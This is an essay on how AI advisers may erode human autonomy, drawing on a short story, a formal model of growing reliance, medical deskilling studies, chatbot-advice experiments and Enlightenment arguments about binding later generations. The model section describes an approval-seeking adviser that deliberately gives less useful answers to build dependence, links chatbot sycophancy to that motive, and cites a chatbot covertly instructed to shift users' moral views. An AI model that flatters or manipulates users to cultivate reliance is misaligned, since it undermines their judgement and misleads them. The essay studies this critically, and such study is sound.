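At first the earring speaks only about major decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts. Finally it uses a language of hisses and clicks, each corresponding to a single muscle movement, and her body learns to obey them by reflex. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large family. None of the 274 wearers on record regretted following the advice. But the priests who prepare the dead for burial admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, had wasted away. An investigator puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

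Nobody in the story is forced to do anything, and none of the advice is bad. A wearer is free to refuse at any stage, but by the end she has little ability left to do so.

The story makes its point partly by stipulating that the earring causes brain damage, which no one expects from a chatbot. One early reader complained that this made the earring too easy to reject, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. Through the glasses, a swindler looks like a swindler, and someone pitching a bad career move has an annoying voice. The wearer controls the strength of the effect herself, by turning a dial that runs from 0 to 1. She will find it hard to say which turn went too far, and that seems closer to how a person would come to rely on a real adviser.

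In 2026, some readers defended the earring. One commented on *sadly the whispering earring*, a post by someone who uses Claude as a diary and planner. The commenter argued that if a wearer still talks and acts like herself after her neocortex has gone, her memories and personality must be stored somewhere, and only the earring is left. The earring would then resemble a machine that copies a mind and destroys the brain in the process, which the commenter would accept if no gentler method existed. On this reading, the wearer survives as a more capable version of herself, and her aims are still served. The opening warning is also evidence against malice, since a malicious earring would have had no reason to give it.

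Another commenter replied that the story says the wearers' lives go well, but not that their characters stay the same. If a wearer would be happier as a different sort of person, the earring will turn her into one, and if she lives by reflex she may not notice. In 2012, a reader had offered a similar defence, asking who cares *who* is living such a good life. Scott Alexander responded by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived about the same life, only better.

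The worm example mostly appeals to disgust, and someone who would accept the copying machine could also accept the worm. The reply about character is better because it identifies something the wearer might lose by her own standards. But the defence is mainly about whether the wearer survives, while a critic of Ines's adviser wants to know who makes her decisions. Another early reader pointed out that he could play better chess by asking a computer for every move. That would perfectly serve his aim of winning, but the computer would be playing the game.

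Some aims include doing the work oneself. A person who wants to solve a puzzle does not want to be told the solution. An anonymous reader suggested that the earring's first piece of advice may be a warning about this. If one of Ines's aims is to work out for herself how to live, an adviser can help by giving her information or keeping quiet, but it cannot do the working out for her.

### A model of growing reliance

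Oberman, who gives the example of a driver who ends up unable to find the route alone, models the same kind of process with an equation. In each round, a person either follows the adviser's recommendation or does what she would have done anyway. Reliance is the probability that she follows the recommendation. This is slightly narrower than the share of her choices that match the advice, because some would have matched it without the adviser's influence.

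Reliance changes from one round to the next as follows:

next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Decay is the fraction of the user's reliance on the adviser that fades in a round. Cultivation is how strongly the adviser's message builds that reliance, for instance through flattery. The model multiplies cultivation by the share of her behaviour that is still independent, so reliance grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

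Suppose reliance starts at zero and cultivation is 0.01 in every round. Working through the equation gives these figures:

| Rounds | Reliance with no decay | Reliance with decay of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |

With no decay, her independent share shrinks by 1% each round, and after 100 rounds about 37% of it is left. With decay of 0.01, reliance settles at 50%, where as much fades each round as the adviser adds. Someone who asked for advice once a day would reach 300 rounds in ten months, and someone who asked once a week would take nearly six years.

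Reliance never rises by more than one percentage point in a round, so she would not have much reason to object at any stage. In round 300 she is as free to refuse as she was in round 1, but she acts on her own plan only one time in twenty. The equation therefore shows that step 2 of the argument is coherent, since it describes a person who can always refuse but seldom does. It does not show that anyone is like this, because the 0.01 was chosen for illustration rather than measured.

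### Why an adviser might build reliance

An adviser can have a motive to encourage reliance even if it doesn't want power. Oberman supposes that the adviser is rewarded by the user's approval, and that a user who already defers second-guesses its answers less and so rates them more highly. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. The second earns less approval now but increases approval in every later round.

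In his example, an adviser loses 0.1 units of approval by sending a message that builds dependence. If reliance was at zero, the message raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in each later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. Suppose reliance returns to zero at the end of every session. In a 15-round session, a dependence-building message in the first round raises approval in 14 later rounds, a gain worth about 0.097 units to the adviser, which is slightly less than the loss. In a 16-round session, it raises approval in 15 later rounds, and the gain is worth about 0.102. Messages sent later in the session have fewer rounds in which to make up the loss, so if the first is not worth sending, none of them is. The adviser therefore does best by giving plain answers throughout a 15-round session but cultivating reliance in a 16-round one.

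This adviser would eventually stop cultivating reliance even if the relationship never ended. As the user's independent share shrinks, each message adds less reliance, and by Oberman's formula the gain is too small to justify another message once reliance reaches about 47%. That takes 64 rounds, after which the adviser gives plain answers and, with no decay, reliance stays at that level. If the adviser valued each round only 1% less than the last, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%. Reaching the 95% in the table therefore requires either an even more patient adviser or one with some other reason to cultivate reliance.

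Ines has used her adviser since childhood, so their relationship has lasted far longer than 16 rounds. Whether the adviser has this motive depends on what her great-grandparents' generation rewarded. If they built it to apply fixed principles regardless of whether users liked the answers, it gains nothing by cultivating her. The motive is easier to suspect in present chatbots. Oberman sees their tendency to agree too readily with users as a visible sign of this motive, although telling people what they want to hear does not necessarily make them dependent.

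### How well the model fits Ines

The model's weakest assumption is that plain, helpful answers build no reliance. Oberman's driver stopped checking the route because the directions were usually right, not because the assistant flattered her. Oberman deliberately left out the quality of advice so that his results would hold however good or bad the advice was. But this makes honest advisers look safer than they are. With no decay, if plain answers had a cultivation of just 0.005, reliance would reach 39% after 100 rounds and 78% after 300, even if the adviser had no motive to increase it. An honest adviser with an excellent record could then lead Ines to variant C, where she cannot decide without the adviser.

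Some of that growth would be reasonable, since Ines has good grounds to follow a more reliable judge more often as she learns its record. The model cannot distinguish this trust from habit because it has no term for mistakes. Its user would keep following directions at the same rate even after a dangerous mistake. We could better test whether Ines trusts the adviser or is only used to it by asking if she would consult it less when its advice got worse. In variant A she might notice a decline because she reads the reasons, but in variant B she would probably find out late, if at all.

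The model also counts only compliance, so it leaves out people who, like Ines in variant A, use the adviser's messages in their own thinking. Oberman acknowledges that such a person can secure at least as much as one who ignores the messages, so his results may overstate her loss. He also concedes that a single number is a crude measure of reliance, because people trust an adviser on some subjects and not on others. Ines, for example, could follow its advice on every housing form but never on music.

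The model also keeps the person's values fixed, which is a more serious omission when the adviser is inherited. It compares the advice with what she would have done anyway, but the adviser may already have shaped that choice. Suppose Ines's classmate wants to be a nurse because he absorbed the adviser's view of a good life before he was ten. He would write "nursing" in an empty box, so his reliance could be close to zero by Oberman's measure, even though the builders have influenced him more than they have influenced anyone who hesitates over the form. Oberman leaves changes in values to later work.

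The equation suggests that an inherited habit of consulting the adviser would fade unless something kept it going. Suppose Ines picked up a reliance of 80% from her parents, and the adviser then did nothing to cultivate it. With decay of 0.01, her reliance would fall to about 29% after 100 rounds. In her town, forms that arrive already filled in and relatives who ask what the adviser thinks probably keep the habit going, whether or not the builders intended this.

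### Losing a skill

In the model, a person whose reliance falls goes back to deciding as well as she did before. Real people may not, because skills can fade with disuse. Oberman notes that this loss of skill could happen without any incentive on the adviser's part, but does not model it. *sadly the whispering earring* describes its writer finishing years-old tasks after starting to use Claude, and wondering whether it was serving as training wheels or whether running one's own life was more like a muscle that weakens without exercise.

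The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill after using AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. One measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

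In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

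With the AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, no higher than the doctors had achieved on their own before it arrived. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would miss this and conclude that the system helped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of such systems for this reason. People in Ines's town could easily make the same mistake. If the service went down for a month and they made poor decisions, they might take this as proof of how much the adviser improves on human judgement, when the cause would partly be their lack of practice.

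The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and other things changed over those months. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early figures were partly luck. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused without the system, which would be a change of habit more than of ability.

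Later studies do not settle whether working with AI erodes doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues with more than 4,700 matched examinations. After the AI was introduced, doctors got no worse at working without it, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, notes that doctors in Okumura's data found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI than with it, and suggests that the system may distract them with trivial growths. That would be a fault in how doctors work with the AI and would not show that they had lost skill. *Bridging the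 Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss.

### When losing a skill is a loss of autonomy

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that even if the Polish doctors did get worse at spotting adenomas unaided, this need not be a bad thing. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining, or to judge which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilots. They think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when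 the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice without it.

No one knows whether the doctors reallocated their attention in this way. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed, which fits the idea, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest decline. It also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the original researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

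Handing work to an AI is ordinary division of labour when the person still decides what the work is for and can take it back, or give it to someone else, if the result is poor. A driver who can't find her way without an assistant still chooses where to go, and if it fails she can ask a passer-by or arrive late. Most people can't repair their own cars or interpret their own blood tests, and few people would say this makes them less autonomous.

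A doctor who could no longer tell when the AI was misleading her would have lost what Buijsman and colleagues call skilled competence, and with it some autonomy within her profession. Her patients would suffer most. The hospital could reduce the harm by having a second doctor check, as long as that doctor had not lost the same skill by relying on the same AI.

Variant C goes further because Ines has lost the ability to set her own goals. When the driver's assistant fails, she still knows where she wants to go, but when Ines's adviser fails, the form sits on her desk. Another person could tell her what nurses earn or which music schools are good, but she would still have no goal to base a decision on. *sadly the whispering earring* describes asking Claude for feedback on a choice between job offers without letting go of the decision completely, which is about the right place to draw the line.

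Whether losing a skill matters depends on the person, because a skill that is a means for one person may be part of the aim for another. A courier loses nothing important if she forgets how to read a map, but a woman who walks in the hills because she enjoys finding her way would lose her reason for going.

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived, so they are a poor guide to someone like Ines, who grew up with an adviser and may never have had a skill to lose. In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees might wait for the system's markings and never develop the systematic way of looking that good endoscopists have. The original researchers agreed that this deserved study and said current evidence was scarce. Trainees would be a closer comparison for Ines, though finding a growth on a screen is very different from deciding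 how to live.

Rosa did have the skill, and she could judge the adviser against her own past decisions. After ten years of following its advice in everything, she could not repeat the comparison, because she would have no recent decisions of her own. If the adviser had become worse, or she had become a better judge of what suited her, she would have no easy way to find out.

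## What studies of people using AI advice have found

Ines and Rosa are invented, and Oberman chose his model's numbers for illustration, but researchers have begun to measure what people do with advice from current chatbots. Their results are easy to misread because "relying on AI" can mean three different things. A person may follow advice after weighing it, as Ines does in variant A. She may follow it without checking it, as she does in B. Or she may be unable to do otherwise, as in C. Counting how many of the town's forms still had the adviser's word in the box would give the same result in all three cases.

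### What people ask for

Some people ask a chatbot to answer personal questions that have no agreed answer, rather than to help them think the questions through. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) calls this "oracle" use. An example is asking "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" Asking what might make a manager's criticism fair or unfair doesn't count, because it leaves the verdict to the person asking.

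In one study, researchers had a language model sort about 68,000 messages from two public collections, most of them sent in 2023 and 2024. Most of the messages were not personal questions. In over 90% of the personal questions about how to understand or judge a situation, people asked for a verdict. In those about what to do, people asked for a decision only about 45% of the time, and otherwise asked for options or likely consequences.

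People therefore seem more willing to let an AI interpret their situation than to let it choose for them. But the interpretation can still strongly influence the choice. If the adviser told Ines that she is someone who needs security, and she then chose nursing herself for that reason, the adviser would have determined much of her decision.

Cheng and colleagues also persuaded 52 American chatbot users to donate their histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose steadily from quarter to quarter. Its correlation with time was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight rise, but this figure doesn't measure how large the rise was. Requests for decisions and interpretations became more common, while requests for options became rarer. The chatbots improved over those years, so people may have asked for more verdicts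 because the verdicts got better. In the older public data the trend was weaker, and only the rise in requests for interpretation held up when the researchers compared it with all messages.

The donors ranked their own uses of AI before seeing the analysis. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions fourth, but it came first in their messages. They ranked asking for help weighing a judgement second, but it came second to last. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use.

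The researchers then showed each donor a report on their own messages. Afterwards, 25 said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and 4 said less. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they meant to ask for fewer verdicts, though nobody checked whether they did. Seven wanted to use AI more.

This resembles Christman's test, which counts a motive as a person's own if she would not disavow it after learning where it came from. Nearly half the donors disavowed some of their habit when they saw it. But the reports' labels may have encouraged this. They divided questions into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to find most of their questions under the first label. The donors were also unusual. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 met the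 requirements, which included regular use of a chatbot for personal matters, and 52 finished.

The study's main limitation is that it records how people ask but not what they do with the answer. In variant A, if Ines typed "What job should I train for?", Cheng and colleagues would count that as oracle use even if she read the reply carefully and rejected it.

### How many follow it

The best evidence on whether people follow AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6%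 of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

In the control group, 59.5% also reported following their chatbot's suggestions, although nobody had told it to give advice. Many people will apparently report following a suggestion about a hobby, and the rate for personal advice was only about 16 percentage points higher. These figures are all self-reported, so some participants may have misremembered or told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

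Luettgau and colleagues were more troubled that people followed serious advice almost as readily as trivial advice. Over 60% reported following it even when the suggested action was hard to reverse, took a lot of time or had large consequences. People who check advice would presumably check serious advice harder and reject more of it, so the similar rates are weak evidence that people followed advice without checking it. But the sensible course may also be more obvious in a serious case, such as when someone with a lump is told to see a doctor.

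Other results suggest that people were acting on their own decisions. Participants were much more likely to follow the advice if they said straight after the conversation that they intended to. Participants also followed surprising advice more often, so the chatbot was probably not just repeating plans they already had. They followed career advice least often, at 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health advice.

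Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. This is a small effect, but the details came from only a few questionnaires. Ines's adviser has known her since childhood, and nobody has tested what effect that much knowledge would have.

The advice did not make people happier in the long run. Just after the conversation, those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The trial therefore does not support the argument that a better life justifies losing some self-government to the adviser, though a single conversation with anyone would seldom transform a person's life.

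The trial also doesn't show how participants made their decisions. Three-quarters said they had followed the advice, but any of them could have been like Ines in either variant A or variant B.

### Whether they check it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people check advice by giving them some wrong advice on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

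In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

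Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting a machine's answer without evaluating it. They contrast it with offloading, where someone uses a tool such as a calculator for part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. They add that surrender is not always irrational, since the machine's answer may be better than the person's own.

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of for themselves, so some participants who gave the same wrong answer would have done so without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The 14-point fall is substantial, particularly as it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. People with access were also more confident in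 their answers overall (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In later experiments, Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, or paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Neither change removed the effect. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

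Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know something. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. The puzzles required an answer, but here participants could always decline to give one. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, so that sensible trust in a good source could not explain a change in behaviour.

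In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added money for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

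| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: AI on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: AI on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: AI on request, money and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI shown unasked, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI shown unasked, money and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

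People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without it. The second experiment also measured confidence, which rose on average from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

When participants could lose money for being wrong, answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, people without AI lost about 4 cents on average over the six questions. People who saw the AI's answer, which they were free to ignore, lost about 39 cents.

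The fourth experiment is the closest to Ines's form, because the suggestion was already there when people arrived. But the fall in "I don't know" answers is not in itself a loss of autonomy. If a friend who is usually right tells someone the colour of the turtle, it would be unreasonable to keep saying "I don't know". These participants went wrong because they trusted an unreliable source and had few ways of finding out that it was unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. Newer models they tried got most of the film questions right.

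The result matters more for questions about one's own life. Nobody gains by staying undecided about a cartoon turtle, but "I don't know yet" may be the best answer Ines can give about nursing at 24, and it might lead her to spend a week on a ward or talk to a cellist. A word already in the box makes that answer less likely if the result carries over from films to careers, which nobody has tested.

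Money changed people's behaviour somewhat. In the second and third experiments, they asked for the AI's advice less often when wrong answers cost them money, and in all three, people using AI got more answers right when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI had affected people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. That puts the participants in variant B of the case rather than variant C.

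### Whether reasons matter

In variant A, Ines reads the adviser's reasons, but the evidence on whether people respond to reasons at all seems to conflict. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five shifted participants' judgements even when it came without an argument. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

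Both results could be true if people notice a bad argument but do not notice when one is missing. In that case, the form in Ines's town has an unfortunate design, because it puts the reasons behind a link she never opens. A weak reason printed beside "nursing" might have put her off.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people choose an adviser for the decision it recommends or for the reasons it gives. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. One recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and argued for it from those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the participant cared about less. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision.

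When asked which adviser they would go to, participants picked the one that shared their reasons but reached a different decision in 40% of cases. That was about 8 points more often than the one that agreed with them completely and 10 points more often than the one that shared their decision but not their reasons. This counts against the idea that people only want an adviser to echo them. They seem to value an argument that starts from what they care about, even if they don't like its conclusion.

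That reading has a weakness, because the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each participant favoured. A participant whose values pointed towards keeping a safe job might have wanted to leave it, and picked the "opposing" chatbot because it agreed with her. The preference also weakened when participants imagined using the same chatbots for new tasks. In those tasks, participants rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices about a consultation and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to follow any advice.

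The study helps explain what Ines misses in variant B. The builders may have recommended nursing because they wanted young people to stay near their parents, while she might accept it because she likes looking after people. Without knowing it, she would then have the kind of adviser that participants chose least often, one that gives the right decision for the wrong reasons.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

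Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for losses of autonomy in ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They and their colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

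One example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her values by pressing her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. It could also distort her action if she asked it to write her public comment and sent one that did not express her view.

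Under this definition, deference is not disempowering in itself. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let others lead. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see her situation accurately or to judge and act by her own values. In variant C, Ines has lost a skill she needs for this.

Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Over 95% of the model's ratings in a smaller set were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for her.

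| Distortion of | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Values | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

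The percentages are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming, where moderate or severe potential appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the group most of Ines's questions would belong to.

The "none found" result is not reassuring, because the researchers relied heavily on expressions of regret. One user, for example, sent a message Claude had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". Regret is good evidence that an action did not express someone's values, but the person must still hold those values to feel it, and must come back and tell the chatbot. Someone whose values had shifted would have nothing to regret. An inherited adviser might have its greatest influence on people who never held any other values, and this method would miss that influence completely. Sharma and colleagues regard their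 figures as a lower bound.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can change people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that presented itself as a neutral ethics coach. It had instructions to raise a user's rating of an immoral event if the rating was low and lower it if it was high, without revealing the direction. According to the paper's title, the changes lasted. A designer who gives such instructions is manipulating people by almost any definition, so the experiment is better evidence of what a dishonest adviser could do than of what an honest one does by accident. The new ratings may also reflect changed judgements about particular events rather than changed values.

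Sharma and colleagues found that, in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Oberman's model would predict this, since he assumed that people who defer rate answers more highly. Flattery could equally produce both the distortion and the thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer, and on Frankfurt's theory such a desire could make the deference their own. But people can like a reply without wanting to live by such replies. Many of the people who donated their messages to Cheng and colleagues presumably liked the answers until they saw how often they had asked.

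In the same feedback data, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

### Who cannot do otherwise

Only one measure in these studies comes close to variant C. Sharma and colleagues also rated how dependent each user seemed on the AI, with the top rating for someone who cannot function without it. More than one conversation in 10,000 received that rating, but fewer than the one in 300 that showed a severely vulnerable user. Because the rating depends on what people type, it may overstate the dependence of someone who writes that he can't get through the day without Claude, and miss someone who really can't but never mentions it.

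Most participants in the experiments could clearly choose not to use the AI. Those in Shaw and Nave's study did not use the chatbot on almost half the puzzles, and in two of the film experiments the prospect of losing 10 cents was enough to make people consult it less. One of the donors said that they ask AI to make decisions when they are under stress, and go back to working things out for themselves when life returns to normal. This is a kind of dependence, but an intermittent one. Another donor said that asking the AI to help them work things out on their own had "never felt like an option", which seems closer to Ines's experience.

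A proper test of variant C would take the adviser away for a while and see what people could still decide. None of these studies did that with personal decisions.

### Compared with what

The donated messages cover less than four years, and the longest of the experiments lasted three weeks. No study could have followed users of AI advice over decades, because ChatGPT was released only in late 2022.

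The studies also have a second gap, which more time would not fix. None of them compares an AI adviser's effect on autonomy with the effect of the influences a person would have without one. Without her adviser, Ines would still have her mother's opinion, her friends' example, the town's customs and the hospital's recruitment posters. To show that the adviser erodes her autonomy, a critic has to show that it leaves her with less autonomy than those influences would.

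The studies closest to this question compare AI with strangers. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with either a chatbot or what they believed was another participant. People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages to the chatbot and 11.1% of their messages to the supposed participant. But the supposed participant was also a chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect how it wrote. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people responded to advice about honesty in the same way whether AI or humans had written it. They followed advice to be dishonest and ignored advice to be honest, as if they wanted an excuse and did not much care who supplied it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred chatbots' advice to the most popular replies on Reddit, but this concerns the quality of the advice rather than anyone's autonomy.

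A mother has much more influence over a young woman than a stranger on the internet does. If Ines would have accepted her mother's advice as often as she accepts the adviser's, and checked it as little, then the adviser has changed who influences her but has not made her less autonomous. If she used to argue with her mother but doesn't argue with the adviser, she has lost something that counting accepted suggestions would not reveal.

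## Whether earlier generations may guide later ones

Ines cannot argue with the people who built the adviser, because they are dead. They will also never see how her life goes, whereas a mother who wrongly talked her into nursing would have to live with an unhappy daughter. In *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, an essay on charitable gifts that outlast their donors, Lechterman (2023) argues that people have some reason to tolerate each other's attempts to shape the society they share, because each may do the same to the rest. That reason does not apply between Ines and her great-grandparents, because she cannot shape their lives in return.

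None of this makes the builders' advice worse, but it raises the question of whether one generation may guide another at all. Several writers argued over that question in the years around the French Revolution.

### The case against the dead

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant described people much like Ines in variant B, where she submits the form without reading the reasons. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he defined "nonage", or immaturity, as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He called it self-imposed when it comes from laziness or lack of courage. His example is a man who has a book to think for him, a pastor to act as his conscience and a physician to decide what he eats. The man's "guardians" keep him dependent partly by warning him that it is dangerous to walk alone, though Kant thought he would learn to walk after a few falls.

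Kant also described something like variant C, where Ines cannot decide without the adviser. He wrote that immaturity can become second nature, so that a man is at first really incapable of thinking for himself because nobody has ever let him try. The builders aren't quite like Kant's guardians, since they never stopped Ines from trying.

Kant also asked whether a church council could bind itself by oath to an unalterable doctrine, and so keep its guardianship over the people for ever. He answered that such a contract would be void even if parliaments and treaties confirmed it, because one age may not prevent later ones from adding to their knowledge and correcting their errors. He would accept a fixed arrangement for a short, definite period, until the public was ready for reform, as long as everyone remained free to publish criticisms of it.

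Ines's town usually passes this test, since anyone may write that the adviser overrates steady work, and living people could then revise it. The town fails in variant D, where nobody alive can change the principles, so criticism has no effect. The builders may have lost the procedure for revising them through carelessness, whereas Kant's council swore an oath. That difference affects how much blame the builders deserve, but their great-grandchildren still can't change the principles.

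In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), a letter from Paris, Jefferson calculated how long one generation may bind the next. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but not damage it. If a man could load his land with debts that outlived him, Jefferson argued, he could consume the produce of several generations to come, and the land would then belong to the dead.

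To find the limit, he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. Half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then most of the adults who had agreed to a debt or a law would have died, and he thought it should no longer be binding. In his view, anyone who enforced a law or constitution for longer would be acting by force and not by right.

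Jefferson's reasoning gives a longer term today because people live longer. If everyone died at exactly 85 and adults were spread evenly between 21 and 85, half of them would be dead after 32 years. If the builders finished Ines's adviser 75 years ago, their authority would have ended 43 years ago, or 56 years ago by Jefferson's own figure of 19 years.

Jefferson considered the objection that the power to repeal a law leaves a generation as free as if the law had expired. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal much harder than it sounds, so a law that lapses unless people renew it is easier to manage than one that lasts until they repeal it. This part of the letter matters most for Ines's town, because the adviser's principles stay in place if the town does nothing. Three generations of doing nothing are therefore weak evidence that anyone chose those principles.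 Jefferson later proposed something milder than automatic expiry. In 1816, as the Wilson Quarterly recounts, he wanted the constitution itself to provide an opportunity for a fresh choice every nineteen or twenty years.

In *The Rights of Man* (1791), the pamphleteer Thomas Paine attacked the English Parliament of 1688 for claiming to bind posterity for ever, and called such government from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". But he accepted that an old law can rest on the consent of the living, because they could have repealed it and did not. A law that its makers declare unrepealable cannot have this consent.

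In Paine's view, the town consents to the adviser as long as living people could revise it. In variant D, they can only keep it as it is or stop using it, so a town that keeps a useful adviser has hardly consented to each of its principles.

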